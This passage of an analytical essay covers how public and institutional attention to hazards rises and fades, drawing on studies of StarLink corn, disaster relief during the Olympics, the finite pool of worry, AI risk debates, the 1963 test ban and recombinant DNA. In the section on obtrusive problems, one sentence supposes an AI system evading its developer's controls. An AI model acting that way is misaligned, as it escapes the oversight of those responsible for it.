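A hazard can remain a minor story even when its coverage peaks. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) tracks coverage of genetically modified crops in the New York Times and the Washington Post from their first mention in 1978 to the end of 2004. Coverage peaked with StarLink, a modified corn that American regulators had approved only as animal feed because of a possible allergy risk. In 2000 the environmentalist Larry Bohlen suspected that it had got into human food, sent taco shells to a laboratory, and took the positive result to a Post reporter he had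 picked from a newspaper database. The story ran on 18 September. Kraft recalled its taco shells four days later, other companies recalled millions of boxes, and StarLink's developer, Aventis, lost an estimated $100 million.

This was a historic peak in coverage of plant biotechnology, but it was modest compared with coverage of other science and food stories of the time. Editors assigned the story mostly to business and science reporters rather than political reporters. It also competed for attention with a close presidential election and then with the disputed vote count in Florida. Polls showed public concern stayed minimal, and Nisbet and Huge describe the regulatory changes that followed as incremental at most.

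The timing shows that coverage followed the discovery of the contamination rather than the contamination itself. News reports that December, which Nisbet and Huge cite, said that the Environmental Protection Agency had known for years that StarLink was getting into food. If so, the contamination that caused alarm in September 2000 had existed for some time without causing any. Nisbet and Huge attribute the low level of controversy to scientists, industry and specialist agencies keeping control of the subject, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect. This is plausible, but their count from two newspapers includes no measure of harm, so it doesn't test their explanation against the simpler possibility that the crops were not very dangerous.

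Peaks may also be getting shorter. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, in *Accelerating Dynamics of Collective Attention* (2019), tracked the 50 most used hashtags on Twitter. A hashtag stayed in that group for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. They found similar changes over longer periods in books, film ticket sales and web searches, but not in scientific citations or visits to Wikipedia. They explained the pattern with a model in which topics compete for limited attention and lose appeal as people see more of them. In the model, faster content production was enough to make each burst of attention steeper and shorter.

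These findings affect comparisons between periods, although they don't measure hazards and most hashtags have nothing to do with risk. If a scare in the 1970s held public attention for a year and one in the 2020s held it for a month, the difference may be because attention now moves faster from any subject to the next. A shorter burst doesn't necessarily mean less attention in total, because a subject can come back more often.

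### Problems that people meet themselves

Some of the best evidence that public concern follows real conditions comes from economic issues. Roy Behr and Shanto Iyengar (1985), in *Television News, Real-World Cues, and Changes in the Public Agenda*, compared CBS's evening news from 1974 to 1980 with polls on the country's most important problem and statistics on the problems themselves. Concern about unemployment rose and fell with the unemployment rate, and the amount of coverage made little difference. Concern about inflation and energy responded to both coverage and conditions. Behr and Iyengar also tested whether public concern influenced coverage. A study that left out real conditions would have attributed to television changes in opinion that prices had caused.

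This agrees with Wlezien's longer series on the economy, but both are tests of public concern, which could follow the unemployment rate even if news coverage does not.

Harold Zucker had already proposed a reason for the difference between issues in a 1978 chapter, *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence*. He called a problem obtrusive if people experience it directly and unobtrusive if they know it mainly from the news. Television coverage tended to rise before public concern did for his unobtrusive issues (pollution, drug abuse and the energy crisis), but not for his obtrusive ones (unemployment, crime and the cost of living), presumably because people notice problems like inflation when they pay their own bills.

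Six issues is a small sample, and whether an issue is obtrusive depends on who is asked. Some people experience crime in their neighbourhood, while others see it only on television. Zucker classed energy as unobtrusive, but drivers who queued for petrol in 1973 had experienced the shortage directly. The distinction still usefully predicts that attention should diverge from the problem most easily where people have no way to check the problem for themselves.

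People experience some AI risks directly but not others. A translator may lose clients to a chatbot, a parent may get a phone call in a clone of their child's voice, and a student may catch a model inventing a reference. People who have experienced these harms will probably stay concerned after newspapers have moved on. But hardly anyone will see firsthand an AI system helping to design a pathogen or evading its developer's controls before the harm is serious. Concern about those risks probably depends heavily on news coverage, so a fall in concern after a year with little coverage would be weak evidence that the danger had shrunk.

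Other AI harms affect people who can't recognise them. An applicant whom a hiring algorithm unfairly rejects gets the same email as other rejected applicants, and may learn of the algorithm years later from a lawsuit. A worker who loses a job may not know whether software or a weak economy caused it. Both people experience the harm directly, but in Zucker's terms it is like an unobtrusive problem, because they need someone else to tell them the cause. An unobtrusive risk can also become obtrusive, as voice-cloning fraud did for people who knew of it only from the news until they or a relative got a call.

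### What governments keep after the peak

Peters and Hogwood used government organisations, which change more slowly than news coverage or public opinion, to test Downs's claim that an issue gets more attention after its peak than it got before it was discovered. They used the *United States Government Manual* to record all 2,071 changes to the structure of the federal government between March 1933 and July 1982. They sorted these into initiations (a new organisation), successions (a replacement for an old one) and terminations (an abolition with no replacement). They argued that organisations are a better sign of attention than budgets, because budgets also grow when more people qualify for a benefit, even if no politician has taken an interest.

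Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Environment had 67% of its changes in the 1970s, and energy had 54%. Natural resources was the least concentrated, with 29% in its busiest decade. Agriculture and commerce peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare and transport in the 1960s, and health in the 1970s, while no area peaked in the 1950s.

Peters and Hogwood then reported that activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, which would support Downs. That average covers only five areas (defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport), because areas that peaked in the 1930s had no earlier decade to compare and those that peaked in the 1970s had no later one. Three problems visible in their own table also make the figure less reliable than it looks.

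- Education doesn't belong in the comparison. Its busiest decade was the 1970s, with 39 changes against 24 in the 1960s, so there is no period after its peak.
- Housing does belong, because it peaked in the 1940s, but the average leaves it out. It had 16 changes in the 1930s and 49 over the three later periods combined, or about 16 in each.
- The periods differ in length. The "1930s" column covers less than seven years and the "1970s" column about twelve and a half.

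Dividing the counts by the number of years gives a mixed result:

| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before | Changes per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transport | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Housing | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Three areas were busier after the peak and two were quieter. The largest increase was in defence, where the Cold War gave the government a reason to keep reorganising its forces after the Second World War. The table partly supports Downs, but a 66% increase does not establish a general rule about what happens after a peak.

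The kind of change is more informative than the number. In commerce, successions made up 38% of the changes in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s, and agriculture shifted in the same direction. After a burst of new organisations, governments mostly spent the next decade replacing and merging them. This fits Downs's picture of institutions that stay in place. It also shows why a count of changes can't measure how long an organisation lasts. Many changes in a decade may mean that a government was strengthening an agency or dismantling it.

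Two other American studies measured how long government organisations survive, with very different results. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of a sample of 175 federal organisations from 1923 still existed in 1973. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62% of the agencies created after 1946 had gone by 1997. Kaufman's sample favours survival because many organisations that started weak had already closed by 1923. So organisations commonly outlast the attention that created them, but young ones are at considerable risk of closing. Even one that survives may do little, as the underfunded Office of Economic Opportunity did to reduce poverty.

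Peters and Hogwood also compared their peaks with 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981. In seven of twelve policy areas, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the decade after. Welfare was the only area where government activity peaked before public concern. Decades are a crude unit, since a law could pass eight years before the public took an interest and still count as simultaneous. Peters and Hogwood also had to infer public concern about defence in the 1940s partly from the wording of a question that began "Other than winning the war". The comparison supports a loose link between public concern and government activity, but it doesn't measure the problems themselves, so it can't show that governments responded to the right things.

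### The Olympics as an experiment

A disaster that kills many people gets more coverage and more aid. Coverage and aid would rise together even if the news had no influence on officials, because deaths increase both. Comparing similar disasters helps, but two earthquakes with the same death toll may still differ in ways that a database doesn't record, such as how many survivors are sleeping outside in winter.

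Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, used the Olympic Games to separate the effect of news coverage from the effect of a disaster's severity. The Games fill the evening news, and their dates have nothing to do with how badly a flood in Bangladesh has hurt people. If floods during the Games get less American aid than equally bad floods at other times, lost coverage is the likely reason. Economists call an event like this an instrument, meaning that it changes the suspected cause (coverage) and affects the outcome (aid) only through that cause.

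Their second instrument was news pressure, the number of minutes a typical network newscast gave to its top three items, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. When O.J. Simpson was acquitted in October 1995, the top three items took an average of 16 and a half minutes, the most of any day that year. On a slow day in early summer they took far less, leaving room for stories from abroad.

Eisensee and Strömberg applied this to 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The American government's Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief in 19% of them, and the networks covered roughly one in ten. Their comparisons allowed for the country, the type of disaster, the month and the year, because both storms and slow news days have seasons. The results were:

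| | Chance of network coverage | Chance of American relief |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster during the Olympics | about 5 points lower | about 6 points lower |
| 2.4 more minutes on the top three items | about 4 points lower | about 3 points lower |

Those drops are large when only a tenth of disasters reach the news and a fifth get relief.

Eisensee and Strömberg also converted the effects into deaths. In their statistical model, the chance of relief rises by 0.0442 for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number killed, and falls by 0.0078 for each minute of news pressure. Pressure ranged from 4.42 minutes to 14.19. To cancel out that difference, the death toll must be larger by a factor of

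exp(0.0078 × (14.19 − 4.42) / 0.0442) ≈ 5.6

A disaster that struck when the news was busiest needed nearly six times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one that struck when it was quietest. By the same calculation, a disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths as one at other times.

Dividing the drop in relief by the drop in coverage gives an estimate of how much coverage affects relief. When news pressure lowers coverage by 4 percentage points and relief by 3, about three in four of the disasters that lost coverage must also have lost relief. Using news pressure and the Olympics together gives an estimate of 68 percentage points, with a standard error of 25, so the true figure could easily be 40 or 90. The Olympics alone give an estimate above 100, which is impossible and shows how imprecise the method is with so few disasters during the Games.

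Because of the instruments used, the 68-point estimate applies only to marginal disasters, which the networks cover on a slow news day and drop on a busy one. The United States would have sent relief after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, and none after a small landslide, whatever else was in the news. Eisensee and Strömberg put the average effect of coverage across all disasters at no more than about 16 points.

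The conclusion that news coverage affects relief depends on the assumption that the Games affect relief only through the news. Officials might instead be busy with the Games themselves, especially when they are a political event, as in 1980, when the United States boycotted Moscow. Eisensee and Strömberg removed the politically troubled summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984 and got almost the same result. Baseball's World Series, which raises few diplomatic questions, had a similar estimated effect, but it gets too little coverage for the estimate to be statistically distinguishable from zero. They also removed the busiest third of news periods in each year, when a crisis might have occupied officials directly. The estimated effect of coverage on relief hardly changed, though it became less precise. These checks make the conclusion hard to avoid, at least for foreign disasters.

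The relief was often small. For most of the period, the declaration that released it let an ambassador spend up to $25,000, and the study measured only whether relief came, not how much. It also did not establish whether officials acted because voters wrote to them, because they wanted good publicity, or because the broadcast gave them new information. Officials may also depend less on the news for problems at home, where people have other ways to find out.

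The study found that attention does respond to harm. A tenfold increase in deaths raised the chances of both coverage and relief by about ten percentage points. But the type of disaster and its location also mattered a great deal. To have the same chance of coverage, a food shortage had to kill 38,920 times as many people as a volcanic eruption, and a disaster in Africa had to kill about 45 times as many as a similar one in Europe. The exact ratios depend on extending the model far beyond ordinary cases, but no plausible correction would make them small.

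One finding is evidence against the theory that audiences get bored, at least over a few days. The networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days.

### Worry during the pandemic

The Olympics displaced news stories, and a new threat might also displace worry. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that fear of one threat leaves less for others. Studies after the 2008 recession seemed to support her, because doubts about climate change increased when people were worried about money. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), which Weber co-wrote, compared this idea with a finite pool of attention, in which a new threat takes time and notice from others but may not reduce worry about them.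 COVID-19 provided a natural experiment, since it arrived suddenly and climate change had not caused it.

*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) compares two surveys of the same British residents. In April 2019, 2,777 people responded, and 1,858 of them answered again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Because the same people were asked both times, a change in the results can't come from a change in who was asked, although the third who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

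Concern about climate change hardly changed. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious it was showed no significant difference. On the fourth, about how serious it was for respondents and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. They were evenly divided on whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the United Kingdom (43% to 42%), but more of them considered climate change the bigger threat to the world (55%, against 33% for COVID-19).

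Attention on Twitter fell by more than half over the same period. Evensen and colleagues searched almost 124 million tweets sent from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the six months after, when "covid" appeared in 1.5%. From the tweets alone, a researcher would have concluded that the British had stopped caring about the climate.

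The survey has weaknesses as a test of worry. Respondents said how serious and how real they thought climate change was, and a person can give the same answers whether calm or frightened. The 14 months between the surveys also included the school climate strikes, the Australian wildfires and a British law to reach net-zero emissions, which might have raised concern as much as the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues thought that unlikely, partly because respondents who had heard of the strikes or the fires showed no greater change in how serious they thought climate change was.

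Evidence from other countries supports this. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* covers the United States, Italy and China, and a separate American sample of people surveyed repeatedly. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change didn't. If anything, worry about the two threats rose together. A poster by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, presented an early version of the research and found the same pattern for terrorism.

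Not everyone accepts that the limit is on attention rather than worry. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, a study of Twitter from 2019 to 2021, found that people posted less about climate change when there were more COVID-19 cases and deaths, and interpreted this as support for a finite pool of worry. But tweet counts measure attention, and a finite pool of attention would produce the same fall. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* says that scholars are divided over the question and that survey research favours a limit on attention. The surveys deserve more weight here because they measured people's views, which tweet counts don't do.

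Worry about climate change may be more likely to hold steady than worry about other risks, because by 2019 most British people had been hearing about it for decades, and familiar opinions tend to be stable. A newer risk that people have barely formed a view on could lose both attention and worry to a competing concern, as may have happened to climate change in 2008.

### Existential risk and present harms from AI

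Critics of warnings about human extinction similarly argue that concerns about AI compete with each other for attention. They say that talk of existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future, draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and fraud. The claim has at least two versions, one about individuals and one about institutions.

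Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether individuals' concern about catastrophic AI risks displaces their concern about present harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Random assignment served the same purpose as the Olympics in the study of disaster relief, because it made the headlines people saw independent of their earlier opinions. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophic risks, and their concern about present harms did not fall. Participants were already more worried about present harms than about catastrophic risks before the experiments.

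The result is strong evidence against a finite pool of worry for AI, at least over the length of a survey. It is weaker evidence about the effects of months of repeated exposure. The experiment also gave each participant something to read, so articles didn't have to compete for space. In a newspaper, an article on extinction might take the place of one on a faulty benefits algorithm, and readers wouldn't see the article it replaced.

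*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes the same distinction. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms, and it treats the effect on institutions, funding and regulators as an open question.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) critiques one form of the institutional argument, in which warnings about extinction increase hype and investment, and the hype distracts from present harms. Each step needs its own evidence. The release of ChatGPT could have made investment and warnings rise together without either causing the other. Even if warnings did attract investment, more money for AI would not necessarily mean less effort on its present harms.

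A researcher could adapt Eisensee and Strömberg's method to test whether attention to existential risk draws institutions away from present harms. The test would need an event that suddenly increased coverage of existential risk for reasons unrelated to present harms. The researcher would then check whether hearings, grants or enforcement on discrimination and fraud fell below their usual level. An open letter or a resignation at an AI company might work, if its timing was unrelated to what regulators were already doing.

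## Technological fears that ended by agreement: nuclear testing and recombinant DNA

Statistics can show that attention to a hazard fell while the hazard stayed the same, but case histories are often needed to show what people thought had happened to it. Two American scares are useful examples because both ended in an agreement. Fear of nuclear weapons dropped out of public life after a 1963 treaty restricted how countries could test them. In 1974 scientists raised an alarm about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, and by the early 1980s most of them regarded the matter as closed. Both agreements had substance, but neither covered everything people had feared.

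### How disputes end

*Scientific Controversies* (1987), edited by Engelhardt and Caplan, collects essays on disputes over science and technology. In one, the philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguishes three ways a dispute can end. In resolution, evidence and argument bring the participants to agree. In closure, something else stops the dispute, such as a court ruling, the loss of a grant or pressure from colleagues. In abandonment, the participants lose interest, retire or die while the question is still open.

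In another chapter of *Scientific Controversies*, Tom Beauchamp used "closure" to mean the end of a controversy, however that end came about, and listed five types of closure. Suppose a town is arguing about whether a factory's fumes give children asthma.

- In sound argument closure, a good study settles the question.
- In consensus closure, the town and the factory come to believe the same thing, rightly or wrongly.
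- In procedural closure, a judge or an agency rules on it.
- In natural death closure, people tire of the argument.
- In negotiation closure, the two sides strike a bargain, such as a taller chimney.

Of these endings, only the study provides much evidence about the fumes. After any of the others, the children may still be wheezing, though a taller chimney might help.

For hazards, a coarser distinction between technical resolution and social closure is often enough. In a technical resolution, concern ends because someone has removed the hazard, reduced it or shown it to be small. Social closure happens when people agree to treat the matter as settled, redefine it or move on, whether or not the hazard has changed. The two can happen together, as when experts agree because an experiment gave reassuring results.

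Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, used the history of the bicycle to describe two ways a dispute over a technology can end. In one, rhetorical closure, someone announces that the problem is solved, and the dispute ends if the relevant people believe it. Early high-wheeled bicycles, for example, threw their riders over the handlebars. An advertisement for the Facile, a somewhat lower machine, promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its rider still sat dangerously high and far forward.

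Their other example, the air-filled tyre, showed closure by redefining the problem. John Boyd Dunlop had introduced the tyre to reduce vibration, but racing cyclists didn't mind vibration, and many engineers thought the tyre ugly and impractical. Then riders with air tyres began to win races, and people came to see the tyre as a solution to a different problem, how to go faster.

Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* recounts how the bicycle's design settled after nineteen years, by which time low wheels and air tyres had dealt with the dangers that put off women and elderly men. The air tyre also reduced vibration, regardless of why racers wanted it. Signs of social closure therefore don't prove that a problem remains.

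Both cases raise the question of whose problem counted. The article *The Social Construction of Technology* describes closure as the point at which an artefact no longer poses a problem to any "relevant social group". People who don't know a hazard affects them, or who have not been born, seldom belong to such a group.

### Nuclear weapons after the test ban

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. The fear that led to it had built up over a decade. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and in 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, began to appear in wheat and milk. During the Berlin crisis of 1961 the American government distributed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet.

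The fear vanished quickly from public life. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that the number of magazine articles about nuclear weapons dropped steeply after 1963. The Student Peace Union's national conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by 1965, and the subject soon disappeared from the list of urgent problems.

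Some of the fall from 64% to 16% could be due to question wording, because Boyer's footnote cites two different publications and the figures may not come from the same question. In January 1963, three months after the Cuban missile crisis and before the treaty, only 24% of people picked the danger of a world war when interviewers gave them a list of eight problems to choose from.

Answers to a single Gallup question do confirm a large fall in concern. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) compiles a series in which foreign affairs of every kind made up 61% of answers about the country's most important problem in December 1962 and 20% in June 1964. The share was back above 50% in most of the 1965 polls, as the war in Vietnam grew. Worry about foreign affairs had returned, but little of it was now about nuclear war. In 1969, when Gallup let people name two or three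 problems, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

Gallup also asked whether people expected another world war within five years, and the answers do not follow the same path at all.

| | 1959 | Early 1963 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named war as the most urgent problem | 64% | no comparable figure | 16% |
| Expected a world war within five years | 19% to 31% in three polls | 24% | 34% |
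| American warheads | about 12,000 | about 28,000 | about 31,000 |
| Soviet warheads (estimates) | about 1,000 | about 4,000 | about 6,000 |

Four times as many Americans called war the most urgent problem in 1959 as in 1965, but slightly more expected a world war in 1965. The share expecting one fell from 53% in September 1961 to 24% in April 1963, four months before the test ban treaty was signed, so the treaty could not have caused that drop.

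Other research suggests that attention changed more than belief did. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded that Americans' beliefs about nuclear war had changed remarkably little in four decades. The main exception was that people had become more pessimistic. About 40% rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor in the 1950s, and about 70% did by the early 1980s. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, drew on more than 500 surveys and found a similar pattern of short bursts of attention and fairly stable attitudes.

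Pollsters had asked Americans about the chance of world war some 200 times since 1944, according to *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (Mueller, 1979), but after 1963 they asked only a handful of times. Because polling fell off along with public attention, there is very little evidence of whether people were still frightened in 1970.

### What the treaty fixed

The treaty largely solved the problem of fallout, so it was a technical resolution for families worried about strontium in their milk. In 1962, the year before the treaty, countries set off 178 nuclear explosions, more than in any other year, and most were in the open air. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but they carried out far fewer tests. The United Nations committee on radiation estimates that the average dose people received from fallout peaked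 in 1963 and had dropped by more than nine-tenths by the end of the century. Instruments could measure fallout whether or not newspapers covered it, as was later true of the ozone layer.

After the treaty, testing fell from the extraordinary level of 1962 but continued underground at 50 to 80 explosions a year worldwide, enough to develop new weapons. Boyer points out that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, but the earlier count is low because both superpowers voluntarily paused testing for almost three of those years. Boyer quotes the physicist Bernard Feld, who in 1975 called the treaty an ecological blessing but "an arms-control disaster".

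The arsenals also grew. According to figures the American government later declassified, its stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and fell to about 24,000 by 1980. The Soviet stockpile grew to roughly 30,000 by 1980, so the combined total rose from about 32,000 in 1963 to about 54,000. A warhead count is a crude measure of danger. The total explosive power of the American arsenal peaked in 1960, seven years before its warhead count, as smaller and more accurate weapons replaced enormous ones. Still, the public had stopped talking about the subject by 1970, which nobody would have guessed from these figures.

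The treaty removed the part of the problem that affected people at home, though many of its supporters had welcomed it as the first step towards getting rid of the weapons. "The bomb" had meant both milk contaminated by fallout and the possible end of civilisation. Once the milk was safe, the other danger was easy to leave to specialists. This resembles Pinch and Bijker's closure by redefinition, except that no one seems to have planned it.

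### Why the subject stayed quiet

Boyer finds two popular explanations for the silence insufficient. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton suggested "psychic numbing", in which people deaden their feelings about a prospect too terrible to think about. Others blamed the Pentagon and its contractors for lulling the public. Boyer objects that both influences were already present in the 1950s, when Americans were marching and writing novels about the bomb, so they can't by themselves explain the later silence.

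Two of Boyer's own five reasons fit the winter of 1963 and so could have started the decline. The treaty gave an impression of progress, which the agreements of 1968 and 1972 renewed. The danger also felt less immediate once the tests went underground and mushroom clouds disappeared from television. Boyer adds that the language of strategy made the decline worse, with its acronyms and reassuring missile names such as Polaris, Poseidon and Minuteman.

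His other three reasons mostly came later, so they are better explanations of why attention stayed low:

- The government promoted nuclear power as the peaceful side of the atom, with most success from the mid-1960s. By 1973, 37 plants were running.
- Strategy became a subject for experts. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, publicly explained deterrence, the theory that each side's ability to destroy the other keeps both from attacking. It let people believe that the weapons were preventing the war they had feared.
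- Vietnam took the activists. At a board meeting in July 1966 of SANE, the main American group against nuclear testing, disarmament was item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. In 1969 the group removed the word "Nuclear" from its name.

Vietnam is the strongest of these three explanations, and Hilgartner and Bosk's model of competing problems would predict its effect. But it can't explain how the decline began, because the Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before the large American escalation of February 1965. A few activists did move early, including a student group at the University of Wisconsin that switched from nuclear weapons to Vietnam within weeks of the treaty's ratification. The movement's revival in the late 1970s also fits the model. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes it partly to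 the end of the Vietnam War, which freed peace groups to work on nuclear weapons again, and partly to radioactive contamination from nuclear power plants, which had once reassured people.

In Boyer's account, the sense of closure reached even Students for a Democratic Society, the leading organisation of the student left, which distrusted the American government about almost everything. Its 1963 manifesto cited the test ban as evidence that officials understood the need to avoid a general nuclear war, and the group turned to other issues. Its organisers in poor neighbourhoods then found that residents cared more about rubbish collection than about the arms race.

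### Whether war had become less likely

Boyer's critics have a good reply, part of which he concedes. The danger depends on how likely anyone is to use the weapons as well as on how many there are. The missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments, which then installed a direct line between Washington and Moscow and began to negotiate. If war became much less likely, people were right to worry less, and the decline in attention was not a lapse.

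The public seems to have drawn this conclusion unusually fast. Of the residents interviewed in two Illinois towns at the end of the crisis, 45% said that it had made war between the superpowers less likely, and 28% said more likely. Mueller argues that an important phase of the Cold War really did end in 1963. He compared 160 poll results from 1947 to 1963 with a daily score of how hostile or conciliatory each side had been, based on the front page of the New York Times. The time period named in the question (such as war within two years or five years) explained 70% of the variation in the answers. Adding the scores and some variables for the Korean War raised that to 90%. Americans became more fearful after a month or two of reported hostility, and less fearful after about four months of conciliatory behaviour by the Soviet Union.

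People were therefore responding, sensibly, to how governments actually behaved rather than to warheads. But the scores came from a newspaper, so we can't tell from Mueller's result whether people were responding to the danger of war or to the reporting of it. A quarrel that neither government made public would not have shown up in the scores or the polls.

On the crude assumption that the harm from a war grows in proportion to the number of warheads, a fall of about 40% in the yearly chance of war would have offset the growth from 32,000 to 54,000 warheads (32 ÷ 54 = 0.59). A fall of that size after the missile crisis is quite believable. The harm probably grew more slowly than the arsenals, since the first few thousand warheads would have destroyed most of the large cities, so a smaller fall might have been enough.

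Nobody could measure the chance of nuclear war, then or since. The absence of one is weak evidence that the risk had gone away. Even if the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding war from 1963 to 1980 would have been 0.99 to the power of 17, or about 84%. The risk certainly remained. In November 1979, a training program running by mistake on the live system caused American warning screens to show a massive Soviet attack.

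The fear of nuclear testing thus ended mainly through technical resolution, and the fear of nuclear war mainly through social closure, though there was some real improvement too. That improvement may well have been large in 1963, but it doesn't explain why people stayed quiet through the 1970s as the arsenals changed, because few of them were following those changes.

### Recombinant DNA: from moratorium to guidelines

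Scientists themselves raised the alarm about recombinant DNA. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, and a colleague asked what would happen if the altered bacteria got out. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other Californian researchers had found a simple way to splice genes, which hundreds of laboratories would soon be able to use.

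In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment until someone had assessed the dangers. One would give bacteria an ability they lacked, either to resist antibiotics or to make toxins. The other would join the DNA of animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to this moratorium.

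About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could restart under containment that matched its likely risk. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, or biological, using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda.

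The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and prohibited some experiments. They were binding on researchers funded by the NIH but not on private companies.

The public controversy peaked after the scientists thought they had dealt with the matter. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard, imposed its own temporary ban on the riskier work. A board of local citizens studied the subject for months and then recommended allowing the work with extra precautions. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, but none became law. The NIH loosened its guidelines in early 1979 and several more times after that, and by 1982 most experiments were exempt. That October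 American regulators approved human insulin made by altered bacteria, the first such drug on the market.

### What the evidence showed

Much of the reassurance concerned a single strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which scientists had grown in laboratories since the 1920s. It had lost much of what a bacterium needs to live in people, and when volunteers swallowed it, it usually disappeared from their bodies within days. In June 1977 about 50 scientists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review such evidence, and the chairman's summary reported general agreement that gene splicing could not turn K-12 into a cause of epidemics.

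Researchers removed another worry the same year when they found that animal genes contain stretches of DNA that a cell must cut out of its working copy before it can make a protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so a random piece of animal DNA in a bacterium was much less likely to produce anything active than people had assumed at Asilomar, although a scientist could still get around the obstacle on purpose.

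Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH ran the most direct test with their colleagues. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice so readily that even a tiny dose should be detectable. In a laboratory with the highest level of containment, they put its complete DNA into weakened K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected. Polyoma DNA that the researchers had cut free from the bacterial DNA still infected mice, so the experiment would have detected a working virus. In another version, they put two copies of the viral DNA end to end in a virus that attacks bacteria. Injecting this virus infected some mice, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself.

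Most biologists found these results, published in March 1979, strongly reassuring. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in Nature later that year that the positive results deserved more weight, since polyoma DNA could now enter mice by a route that does not exist in nature. They were right that the experiments had not shown the risk to be zero. But the polyoma virus was more dangerous to mice than the bacteria carrying its DNA, and the experiments were a severe test because they used a complete virus instead of isolated genes.

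### The narrowing of the question

The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Biology or Molecular Politics?* (1986) that agreement came from changing the question. Early discussions had covered a range of hazards. Altered bacteria might infect the people who worked with them, pass their new genes to hardier bacteria in the gut, or make hormones and other proteins there that harmed their host. Industry might later grow them by the thousand litres. In Wright's account, the meetings of 1976 and 1977 narrowed attention to whether K-12 could cause an epidemic. The answer was no, and it was then treated as an answer about the other hazards too. She linked this narrowing to biologists' wish to head off legislation, and wrote that the public summaries sounded more certain than the discussions had been.

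The evidence on timing gives her good support. The Falmouth meeting came well before the Rowe–Martin results, and some participants later wrote to the NIH that they had not agreed that K-12 was unlikely to pass genes to wild strains. The first relaxation took effect about two months before the results were published, although officials may have known them earlier because the NIH had run the experiments. Later relaxations covered other hosts, such as yeast, about which the K-12 evidence showed little.

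Scientists can reply that they had to narrow the question to answer it. "Is gene splicing dangerous?" is too vague to test, but an experiment can show whether a particular strain infects a mouse. An epidemic was also what the public had feared most, so it made sense to study that first. Wright's argument explains why biologists agreed when they did, but it can't show that they were wrong.

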